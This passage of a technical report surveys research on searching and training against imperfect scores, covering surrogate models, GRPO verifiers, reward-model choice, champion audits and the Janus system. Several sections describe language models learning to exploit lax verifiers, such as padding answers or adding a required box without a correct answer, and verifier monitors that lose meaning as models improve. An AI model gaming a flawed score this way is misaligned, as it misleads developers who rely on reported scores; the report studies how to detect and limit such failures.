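Fine-tuning one language model on the score also backfired on CIFAR-100. The best one-epoch accuracy among its programs rose from 16.5% to 24.6%, but the best final accuracy fell from 58.3% to 49.1%. On SVHN, where the score was informative, fine-tuning the same model raised the best final accuracy from 93.6% to 95.9%.

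Shrestha and colleagues argue that choosing the highest of thousands of unreliable scores favours overrated programs, and that the language models avoided this by producing few candidates. But the language models may also have written better programs. If the score were unrelated to quality, the brute-force finalists would be neither better nor worse than randomly chosen candidates.

They propose separating the two explanations by drawing small random sets from the brute-force programs, training them fully without using the score, and comparing them with the language models' programs. They did not run this control. Each accuracy also comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

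### Training steps that teach nothing

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them. This happened in 137 of 150 steps with the verifier that checked only the stated decision.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a limit on how much one group can teach the model when every score is +1 or −1 and there is no KL penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. If a share p of the answers score +1, then

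$$\sigma = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

and the average size of the adjusted scores is also σ. The group's update to the model is therefore at most Mσ, where M limits how strongly any single answer can affect the model's parameters. The limit is highest when half of the answers pass. It falls by 40% when 90% pass and reaches zero when they all do.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to each prompt. If each answer has a 90% chance of passing, 43% of the groups will have identical scores, and the model can't learn from them. At 99%, this rises to 92%, and the system has to generate about 13 groups to get one the model can learn from. *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that the training signal also disappears when every answer fails.

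When all eight answers in a group pass, they may all be good, in which case the model has little left to learn. But if they pass because the test is lax, the model could still improve, though it can't learn how from the score.

A training step without a signal can still change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly kept the model close to where it started.

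Developers can discard groups of answers that all receive the same score and generate more, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that generating the discarded answers has already used compute. It proposes estimating each prompt's difficulty beforehand and skipping any that seem too easy or too hard. Neither method checks whether the remaining differences in score are correct. If a verifier rewards padding, the remaining groups may be the ones that train the model to pad its answers.

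### How a mediocre score can stall learning

Training can also stall when the score varies and correctly ranks the best output first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this in a simple model with one prompt and a limited set of outputs. Each output has an adjustable number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the output more probable. Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, changes the logits at the rate

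$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[S(y) - \bar S\big],$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability and $\bar S$ is the average score of the model's outputs. An output with an above-average score gains, but the gain is small if the model rarely produces it.

Consider three outputs with an average starting score of zero.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score | Initial change in logit |
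|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Tempting | 50% | −1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Bad | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.45 |

Only the tempting output is scored wrongly. The good output still has the highest score, so maximising the score would not give a bad result, and in that sense there is no reward hacking. But the tempting output's logit rises eight times as fast as the good output's, because the model produces it ten times as often.

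In a numerical solution of the equation, the tempting output's probability first climbs above 98%, while the good one's falls to about 1%. The average score rises from 0 to nearly 0.8, but the average true value drops from −0.90 to −0.98. The good output eventually dominates, but its probability takes more than 500 units of training time to reach 50%. This would take about 8 units if the tempting output had its correct score of −1.

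A stall like this can occur when a poor output starts out more probable than the best one and scores between the initial average and the best output's score. Under some further assumptions, Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks. Their guarantee for the ratio of slow to fast training time is much weaker, since doubling the guaranteed ratio would require the best output to start about 8,000 times less probable.

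The same reasoning shows how an error can help. Suppose the tempting output is really worth 0.8, which makes it decent but not the best. The accurate score now causes the stall, and wrongly scoring this output at −1 prevents it. However, the wrong score is better only if training continues long enough for the good output to take over. After 5 units of training, the accurate score gives an average true value of 0.67, while the wrong one gives less than 0.1.

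Other errors make little difference. Lowering a score that is already below average usually has little effect on the final result. So does an error on a very rare output, at first, because the output's influence is proportional to its probability. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee requires such outputs to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. Rarity doesn't protect best-of-n in this way, because it can select a rare overrated answer as soon as the model writes one.

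Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt came with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one.

Partial credit can cause a stall, and the all-or-nothing reward could teach both requirements, but in the main example it worked in only about half of the runs. In the others the model learned neither, because it rarely produced a fully correct response and so had almost no signal to learn from. With some other pairs of requirements, half points worked better, even though one requirement was much easier than the other.

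### Decisions based on the reported score

In the three-output example, a team that saw the average score rise from 0 to nearly 0.8 might well extend training or start a larger run, even though the outputs had become worse. A score near its maximum can also lead a team to stop too early, because the work looks finished even when the answers could still improve a lot.

A team that relies on scores can also choose the wrong method to expand. Shrestha and colleagues compared nine methods on CIFAR-10. Brute-force search ranked first by best one-epoch score but fifth after 20 epochs. OlympicCoder, an off-the-shelf language model, ranked sixth by score but second after 20 epochs, and evaluating its ten programs for one epoch took about seven minutes. Fully training ten programs from one method takes about 2.4 GPU-hours, so a team could check the leading methods before running a 72 GPU-hour search.

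Choosing which reward model to train with is a similar decision. Shang and colleagues trained several small language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to measure true value. One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked answers correctly 82.8% of the time, the sixth-best result. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered true value by 1.95, while each of the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. But when they trained OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the same reward model gave the largest improvement. The least accurate reward model, at 77.8%, raised true value for both language models.

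Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors that their theory predicts are harmless. The adjusted measure usually predicted the training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. A short trial run with the actual language model may therefore be a safer guide than the accuracy figure, provided someone measures true value at the end.

### When a flawed score still pays

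A search doesn't need an accurate score to be worth its cost. Let $h_0$ be the share of good candidates in the pool. Testing random candidates costs $c/(h_0 s)$ per confirmed success, while a search costs $(K+mc)/(mhs)$. The search is cheaper when

$$\frac{h}{h_0} > 1 + \frac{K}{mc}.$$

So the search saves money only if the score multiplies the hit rate by more than one plus the ratio of search costs to testing costs. Suppose a search costs $20,000 and is followed by 100 tests at $1,000 each. It breaks even if it raises the hit rate by a factor of 1.2, for example from 0.1% to 0.12%. If it raises the hit rate to 1%, 99 of every 100 tests still fail, but the total cost per confirmed success falls from $1.1 million to about $133,000.

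If each test cost only $1, the same search would have to multiply the hit rate by 201. A flawed score is therefore most useful when tests are expensive, but its failures also cost the most then.

The search cost K should include any measurements bought to train the score. If the team bought 200 measurements at $1,000 each, the required factor rises from 1.2 to 3.2. The hit rate should also come from the search the team runs, since it may be far lower than the rate in a search through a smaller pool.

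Some scores take a lot of computation, so each use leaves less of the budget for true evaluations. Multi-fidelity optimisation combines accurate measurements with approximate ones that use less of the budget. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) counts an accurate measurement as 1 unit of budget and an approximate one as ρ units. With a budget of 100 and ρ = 0.5, taking 100 approximate measurements leaves enough for only 50 accurate ones.

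*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) varied the price and quality of cheap measurements on two artificial problems. Cheap measurements helped when they cost a tenth as much as accurate ones (ρ = 0.1) and their squared correlation with the accurate ones was above 0.9. When they cost half as much (ρ = 0.5) and the squared correlation was below 0.75, using them could be slightly worse than using accurate measurements alone.

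To study how accurate a score has to be, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, replaced the learned score with a program that had access to the true values but returned the wrong answer for a chosen share of comparisons. They used it in evolutionary searches on six standard test problems, with 2,000 true evaluations per search.

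One type of search used the program to choose which new candidates received a true evaluation. When the program was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, the search did about as well as one without a score. At 60%, it did significantly better on five of the six problems in 30 dimensions. Another type of search ran for 30 generations on the program's answers alone before each true evaluation. At 50% accuracy, it did worse than a search without a score on most problems, but at 60% it improved markedly.

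The very low break-even point in these results may not hold for a trained network, because the program's errors were unusually harmless. It drew a new random error for every comparison, so a candidate that won one comparison by luck could lose the next, whereas a trained network that overrates a candidate does so every time. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that real scores are more accurate in some regions than in others, and their program did not simulate this.

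Liu and colleagues' results were less encouraging with a real surrogate, which predicted a program's performance from that of programs with similar code. In four of five engineering tasks, searches that used it to choose programs for true evaluation did worse than searches with no surrogate, both on average during the search and at the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that programs with similar code can behave very differently. The comparison used only three runs per method on each task. Their own system, *Janus*, also uses a learned score and cut the number of true evaluations needed by more than half on average, so using a learned score was not itself the problem.

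## Correcting the score while the search runs

During a search, we can use true evaluations to check whether selecting by the score still works well, to refit the score, or to decide when to stop, as well as to accept or reject finished candidates. These extra uses leave fewer tests for the finalists, so they are worthwhile only if they improve later choices enough to make up for the lost tests.

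### Testing what the score chooses

Ma and Zhao propose an audit that imitates the search. Suppose a search will pick the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. The auditor draws 100 candidates from the same source and tests only the one with the highest score. The auditor repeats this with new pools and counts how often the selected candidate's score exceeds its true value by more than a fixed tolerance. If this happened in 1% of searches, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no such errors in 300 rounds. So 300 rounds without one, at one test each, give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

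Testing random candidates is much less efficient. If the score overrates a share p of all candidates, a pool of N contains at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np,$$

and in the worst case an overrated candidate wins every such pool. With p = 0.1% and N = 100, that is 9.5% of searches. Yet 300 tests of random candidates would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. To guarantee a rate below 1% from random tests, the auditor would have to show that the score overrates fewer than about one candidate in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 clean tests, or N times as many as the audit of champions. Ma and Zhao prove both halves of this comparison in their Theorem 10.

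A safe score can also fail a test on random candidates. On the gradient-boosting task described earlier, one deliberately conservative surrogate overrated 4.8% of all candidates, nearly 500 times the permitted share, but in pools of 100 it never overrated the candidate it scored highest.

A score can pass this audit and still pick bad candidates. A basketball formula that predicts 5 for a player worth 5 and 3 for a player worth 10 never overrates anyone, so it passes, but the club still signs the worse player. To detect this failure, Ma and Zhao use two tests per round. The auditor tests the champion of a pool and one new candidate drawn at random, and records the rate q at which the new candidate is better by more than the tolerance. A search through N candidates goes wrong only if at least one of them beats the champion by more than the tolerance. Each does so with probability at most q,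 so the failure rate is at most Nq.

To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% in pools of 100, the auditor has to show that q is at most 0.1%. This takes 5,990 tests even if no new candidate beats the champion.

Theorem 14 limits how far a cleverer audit could reduce the number of tests. Suppose the score puts half of all candidates at the bottom of the ranking. In the harmless case, every candidate is worth the same, so nothing is lost by following the score. In the harmful case, one small group in the bottom half is far better than everything else, and the search almost never picks from it. The score doesn't indicate where the group is, so the auditor has to test one possible group after another. For pools of 100 and a 10% limit, there are 250 possible groups. The number of tests needed therefore grows in proportion to the pool size divided by the permitted failure rate. For these numbers,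 however, the proof shows only that about 110 tests are necessary, far fewer than the 5,990 the audit uses.

The two-test audit can reject even a perfect score. A new candidate is as likely as any other to be the best of 100, so it beats a perfectly chosen champion of the other 99 in one round out of 100. If the margin of these wins is usually larger than the tolerance, q is close to 1% and the limit Nq is close to 100%. On an artificial task with several nearly equal peaks, the limit for a perfect score was about 73%, although its real failure rate was zero. Ma and Zhao point out that counting only new candidates that score below the champion would fix this.

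### What an audit buys

The two-test audit can help someone choose between scores even when it can't certify one. Ma and Zhao ran 120 rounds for each of the 432 surrogates whose R² predicted regret unevenly. Across the six combinations of task and training data, the rank correlation between q and the regret of later searches ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for R². The gap was largest for the neural-network designs with a random training sample, at 0.90 for q and 0.38 for R².

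Some of that success is unsurprising, because the audit measures almost the same thing it predicts. It also used 240 tests per surrogate. The support-vector task has only 576 candidates, so the audit needed 42% as many tests as testing every candidate. Checking an audit requires a benchmark where every candidate's result is known, but such benchmarks are small enough to test in full without an audit.

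Guaranteeing the value of the champions takes much less testing than guaranteeing their regret. The auditor draws 120 pools of 100, tests the champion of each and uses the 12th lowest result as the floor. Ma and Zhao prove that, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of later champions will fall below it. This holds for any score, because the floor depends only on the champions' tested values, but a poor score produces a low floor.

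They compared this with a standard method that calibrates the score on 120 random candidates, then sets a floor by subtracting a safety margin from each prediction. Both floors were supposed to fail at most 20% of the time. Over 16 combinations of surrogate, task and training data, the audit's floor failed for 4% to 15% of champions. The standard floor worked about as intended on random candidates but failed for up to 99% of champions.

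By Theorem 12, such an audit saves tests when any candidate above a certain standard will do and new candidates are easy to generate. It saves none for someone who has to prove which candidate on a fixed list is best, because that normally means testing all of them. If the standard is the top 1%, random testing needs 100 tests per success. On the neural-network designs, using the score to choose from pools of 100 yielded a top-1% design about 25% of the time, so each success took about four tests.

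That figure leaves out the 200 tests that trained the score and the 120 that audited it. The table includes them.

| Successes wanted | Tests per success | Saving over random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 1.2 times |
| 25 | 17 | 6 times |
| 100 | 7.2 | 14 times |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23 times |

Random testing is a weak baseline. A search that learned from its own test results without an audited score would also beat it, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that such a search could close part of the gap. The benchmark has only about 156 designs in its top 1%, and the calculation allows the same design to be found twice. The savings in the lower rows therefore assume a much larger supply of good designs than the benchmark has.

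### When an audit expires

An audit applies to one score and one source of candidates. If developers retrain the score, the champions may change, and the old results don't cover the new ones. The same is true if the candidates come from a language model that changes during training.

Ma and Zhao tested the effect of adding more weak neural-network designs to the candidates. Under their theory, a shift of less than 1% in the distribution could make the floor worthless. In their tests, the failure rate first exceeded the promised limit of 20% at a shift of about 20%, and only slightly. A new audit of 120 tests restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. New audits also worked in all 24 cases where the measure of true value changed from accuracy on one set of images to accuracy on another.

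The slow decline is less reassuring for a search guided by its score. Weak designs rarely win a pool, so adding them hardly changes the champions. But a search that builds on its high scorers adds overrated candidates, which win often. It might need a new audit after every round, and 120 tests per round is more than many projects can run.

### How an audit can lose its meaning as a model improves

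An audit can also fail because the model producing the candidates gets better. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which success requires two things. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem may have to be both correct and in a box. One checker tests only for the box. To monitor it, developers take new answers from the model and measure how often the checker scores a fully successful answer above a failed one. A result of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

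Let q now be the share of failed answers that do have the box. The monitored figure is then

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with answers that lack the box, which the checker is meant to detect. $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares successes with wrong answers that have the box, which the checker can't distinguish from successes. A perfect checker therefore has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, which gives A = 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failed answers that have the box. Its A is 0.92 when q is 16%, but only 0.52 when the model has learned to use the box and q is 96%.

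Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training raised the share of fully successful answers from 30% to 65%, while the monitored figure for the learned box checker fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker's ability to recognise a missing box hardly changed, going from 0.997 to 0.995.

A developer who trusted the monitor might replace the checker with a worse one. Suppose another checker is less reliable about boxes, with $A_{\text{own}}$ = 0.9, but partly recognises correct answers, with $A_{\text{cross}}$ = 0.7. Once more than a third of failed answers have the box, the monitor scores this checker higher than the perfect one. When 96% have it, the imperfect checker gets 0.71 and the perfect one gets 0.52. A task on engine designs showed a weaker form of this reversal, where an exact check of feasibility got 0.515 and an imperfect learned one got 0.532.

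Retraining the checker on the model's latest outputs can make it much worse at recognising failures. In the third task, language models wrote programs for processing heart recordings, and the checker had to recognise programs that stayed within limits on time and memory. After training, the models rarely broke those limits, so their outputs gave the checker few failures to learn from. The table shows how well retrained checkers recognised such failures in programs the models wrote before training. Every checker scored 1.000 before it was retrained.

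| Model and type of checker | Retrained on overall success | Retrained on the limits | Retrained on the limits, with old programs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neural network | 0.883 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama, decision trees | 0.567 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Phi, neural network | 0.908 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Phi, decision trees | 0.519 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the checkers retrained on overall success filtered 16 programs down to one, that program broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often. Even correct labels weren't always enough, because the new data could contain too few failures to learn from. Adding programs from before training solved the problem in all four cases.

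Keeping old failures is compatible with testing champions because the two serve different purposes. Testing champions measures how well a score selects from the current candidates, while keeping old failures helps a checker continue to recognise mistakes that may return when the model or the prompts change. Cieślak and Łubiński used small checkers and one main benchmark for retraining, so the size of the damage could be quite different for a large reward model. But the fall in the monitored figure follows from the formula, so it occurs whatever the size of the checker.

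### Measuring a simulator's mismatch before the search

Sometimes the mismatch can be measured before optimisation begins. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) does this for genetic circuits, sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell. A designer picks three or four genetic switches from a library. A simulator that needs little computation predicts how clearly the circuit's "on" and "off" signals differ on average. More detailed models predict how much individual cells vary, how fast the circuit responds and how much it slows the cell's growth.

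Flynn enumerated 21,362 designs from five libraries, found the design that the fast simulator ranked first in each group, and looked up its value in the detailed models. Regret ranges from 0, if that design was the best, to 1, if it was the worst. Over 72 comparisons, regret averaged 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and zero in only six.

The answer depended heavily on what counted as true value. For one yeast library, the average regret was 0.113 when judged by signal quality in individual cells but 0.801 when judged by growth. The low-compute simulator doesn't include the burden on the cell, so a search that uses it picks switches that slow growth without any penalty. Much of the regret therefore comes from a goal missing from the score, like the rooms missing from the cleaning robot's score. Calculating the same signal more precisely would not remove that regret.

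Flynn also had language models propose designs for a yeast circuit and select them by the score from a low-compute simulator. As the search went on, regret in growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret in the separation between signals fell from 0.313 to 0.199. Both comparisons used the same proposals, and for separation the design that simulator ranked first was also the true best. More search therefore raised or lowered regret depending on whether the score matched the goal.

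Anyone who can run the detailed model on every design can choose the best one without the faster simulator. The measurement is more useful if a small set of designs can indicate a mismatch in a larger one, but the evidence for this is mixed. The enumeration ignored the order of the switches, which can matter. When Flynn included every order in eight of the groups, regret stayed above zero in all eight, but it changed by 0.273 on average, and in the worst case it fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The method can therefore show that a mismatch exists, but it's a poor guide to its size elsewhere. The detailed models are also still models, built from laboratory measurements of single switches, and nobody tested the complete circuits in cells.

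### How Janus keeps errors out of the population

Liu and colleagues' system *Janus* lets scores decide which programs to test next but never which programs to build on. It repeats four steps.

1. A language model alters programs that have already passed a true evaluation, and the new versions join a queue.
2. A group of scoring programs, which a language model also writes, rates each program in the queue.
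3. At regular intervals, *Janus* takes the most promising program and gives it a true evaluation. Only a program with a valid result can become a parent.
4. The result joins an archive. After each batch of results, *Janus* refits the scoring programs, chooses the best of them and rates the queue again.

An overrated program can therefore waste one test, but it can't have descendants unless its real result is good enough for it to be kept. In the earlier example of answers that grow too long, the search would rank the 350-word answer by its true value of 5.5 instead of its score of 6.5, which puts it below a 300-word answer worth 6.

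*Janus* orders the queue by

$$w_q\,p(x)\,s(x) + w_u\,p(x)\,\sigma(x) + w_n\,\eta(x).$$

Here s is the predicted quality, p the predicted chance that the program is valid, σ the uncertainty, and η how different the program's code is from programs already in the population. The weights w set the balance between the terms. Suppose all three weights are 1 and two programs each have a 90% chance of being valid. A familiar program with s = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1 gets 0.91. A less familiar one with s = 0.6, σ = 0.4 and η = 0.2 gets 1.10, so it is tested first despite its lower predicted quality. Testing it may reveal a mistake in the score that testing another familiar program would not.

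The scoring programs compete too. *Janus* rates each of them on the archive by

$$F = \lambda_R(1-R_k) + \lambda_N N_k + \lambda_\rho\,\rho.$$

$R_k$ is the regret if the search tested only the k programs that the scorer ranks highest. $N_k$ measures how closely those k match the true top k in order, and ρ measures how well the scorer's ranking agrees with the true ranking over the whole archive. $R_k$ and $N_k$ get most of the weight, because mistakes far down the ranking rarely affect which programs *Janus* tests. *Janus* also keeps a separate record for each region of similar programs, and a scorer loses influence in a region when the programs it recommends there turn out badly.

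Liu and colleagues compared *Janus* with a baseline search that used the same starting program and budget but no learned scores. The table shows how many true evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Baseline | *Janus* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
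| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1%. The two largest reductions come from tasks where the baseline needed fewer than 30 evaluations, so they save few evaluations. The total across all five tasks falls by a similar proportion, from 396 evaluations to 180. With only three runs per method, the small saving on the light-separating task could easily change.

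Removing parts of *Janus* gives some idea of why it works. When Liu and colleagues chose scoring programs only by their agreement over the whole archive, the final improvement fell by 38% on the light-separating task but by only 3% on the network task. Switching off the regional records reduced the improvement by 42% and 18%, respectively. *Janus* needs fewer tests than the baseline, but it used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per evaluation. With a weaker language model, it was behind the baseline on average during the battery search, although it finished ahead.

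All five true evaluations were simulations, including the one for batteries. *Janus* corrects its scores towards whatever the simulation measures, so a mismatch like the one Flynn found would carry over into its scores. Its budgets were small. The light-separating task had 70 evaluations, so an audit of 120 champions would have needed more evaluations than the whole search. *Janus* can do without an audit because it offers no guarantee about untested programs.

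### Learning from results that the search selected

A score that learns from the search's own results has a biased training set. The search mostly tests candidates that the score rates highly, so the data contain few corrections for good candidates that the score rates too low. *Janus* partly compensates by keeping varied programs and invalid ones in its archive, as well as the best and the most recent, and by sometimes testing unranked programs.

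Ma and Zhao measured the effect of this bias on an artificial task with 12,000 candidates, one broad region of good candidates and three misleading peaks. They trained random forests on different sets of test results and audited them. The score needed 600 randomly chosen results to qualify for the guarantee of at most 10% failures, but 1,800 when each batch tested the candidates with the highest predictions. On a simpler version of the task, some searches that chose candidates by highest prediction kept testing around a misleading peak and yielded little information about the good region.

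A second experiment seems to show the opposite. Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions, made some of them too high and then corrected them one at a time. Correcting the highest predictions first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 tests, while correcting random ones had not restored it after 6,400. The results probably differ because the only errors in these scores were that some were too high. The good candidates already had the right scores, so it was enough to correct the overrated ones above them. With a score trained from scratch, the search also has to find good candidates that are ranked too low, and testing the highest-ranked ones won't reveal them.

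It therefore makes sense to make most corrections near the top and some elsewhere, but the right proportions depend on which kind of error is more common. Even the most efficient way to obtain the guarantee took 7,342 tests, including the audit, while testing every candidate would have taken 12,000.

### Stopping before the score misleads

Instead of correcting the score, a search can use it less aggressively. HedgeTune, the method by Khalaf and colleagues mentioned earlier, looks for the number of drafts at which the average true value stops rising. If r(u) is the average true value of answers at rank u, that point satisfies

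$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,u^{n-1}\,(1+n\ln u)\,du = 0.$$

In the earlier example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, the solution is n = 3.9, so the system should compare four drafts.

Estimating r(u) requires measuring the true value of answers at different ranks, especially near the top. A random sample of 20 answers has a 36% chance of including none from the worthless 5%. True value would then appear to rise all the way to the top rank, and generating as many drafts as possible would seem best. Deliberately testing high-scoring answers reduces this risk. Like an audit, the stopping point is no longer valid once the score or the language model changes.

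Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't correct the score. If the same tests were used to retrain the score to rank the worthless top 5% last, the best of 50 drafts would have an average true value of 0.93, compared with 0.62 for the best of four under the uncorrected score. HedgeTune is therefore most attractive when the fault is hard to describe or the developers can't retrain the score.

### Conservative scores and ensembles

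Other methods lower the score where it seems least reliable. Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, are trained to match the measurements while giving lower scores to designs that a gradient search would move towards. The method relies on the dangerous errors lying away from the training data. It would help with the 800-word answers, but not with confident wrong answers that are common in the training data and that the annotators preferred.

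An ensemble trains several versions of a score and compares them. A cautious search might then maximise

$$\bar S(x) - k\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the versions, σ is their spread and k sets the degree of caution. This assumes that the versions disagree where they are wrong. The average alone already reduces random error. In the earlier example of two answers worth 7 and 6, a single score puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, but the average of ten independent scores does so only about 1% of the time. If all ten learned from annotators who favour a confident tone, however, they will agree on the wrong answer and the spread will give no warning.

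For genetic circuits, Flynn found that cautious scores did worse than the plain score in three of four comparisons. Flynn also applied several cautious rules directly to the enumerated designs. Of the 608 choices these rules made, 61 were better than the plain score's choice, 137 were worse and 410 were no different. The ensemble's spread was almost unrelated to how far a design fell short, with a median rank correlation of 0.09.

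The likely reason is that all the versions came from the same simulator. None of them included the burden on the cell or the differences between individual cells, so neither factor could make their predictions differ. Ensembles of neural networks trained on human preferences may make more varied errors than these versions did. Still, the result shows that a penalty meant to make the search more cautious can, if misplaced, push it away from good designs and towards bad ones.

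Whether errors lie far from the training data also depends on the type of model. Ma and Zhao looked for warning signs in 60 linear models and 60 sets of boosted decision trees. They called a model dangerous if it overrated its champion in more than half of all pools of 1,000. For the linear models, a highest prediction far above every value in the training data was almost enough to identify the dangerous ones. This sign ranked a dangerous model above a safe one 99.6% of the time. For the trees it did so only 37% of the time, which is no better than guessing, given that only seven of them were dangerous.

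A training method that works once may fail when repeated. Ma and Zhao trained two conservative surrogates on the support-vector task in the same way, each meant to predict a value that most candidates would exceed. One worked as intended. The other overestimated 11.6% of all candidates by more than the tolerance, but 30% of its champions in pools of 100. Conservative training can lower the risk, but confirming that it has requires testing the particular model's champions.

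### Using a second score as a filter

A second score can remove some overrated candidates before the expensive tests. In the invented pool of 20,000 from earlier, the 100 top-scoring candidates are overrated and the next 20 are good. Suppose a second score rejects 80% of the overrated candidates and 20% of the good ones. Applying it to the top 120 leaves 20 overrated and 16 good candidates. A budget of 100 tests covers all 36, so the search finds 16 good candidates instead of none.

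Filtering with a second score works only if the filter is applied to enough candidates. The first score's top 100 contains no good ones, so re-ranking only those cannot help. The second score must also make different mistakes from the first. If it shares the first score's flaw and rejects none of the overrated candidates, all 100 stay at the front and the search still finds no good candidates.

A good filter also delays the harm from searching further, but does not prevent it. With these error rates, the number of good candidates found peaks at 44, in a pool of about 56,000, instead of 17 in a pool of about 16,700. By 100,000 candidates, the overrated ones that pass the filter fill all 100 tests, and the search again finds no good candidates. If the search generates new candidates and keeps those that pass both scores, it may also come to exploit errors in the second score.

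Flynn tried a learned correction of this kind, a model that predicts the difference between the fast simulator and a detailed one. For growth in the yeast library, 64 evaluations of the detailed model were enough to recover 77% of the quality lost by relying on the fast simulator's choice. In an *E. coli* library, the same approach still produced a worse design than the fast simulator's best. Corrections for signal quality were less reliable: they predicted the difference well on random designs, but their median R² was only 0.21 on the designs that the search returned. The correction had its own errors away from its training data, and the search returned designs that exploited them.

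Running the detailed model on the leading designs worked better. Flynn's rule uses 34% of the budget for this and the rest for searching with the fast simulator. Over 360 combinations of circuit, goal and budget, the average excess regret was 0.016 for the rule, 0.034 for the detailed model alone and 0.305 for the fast simulator alone. Flynn chose the 34% using the same data and held out no library, so the rule may do less well on new libraries. The rule beat the fast simulator in 330 of the 360 cases. Against the detailed model alone it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large regrets rather than from winning more often.
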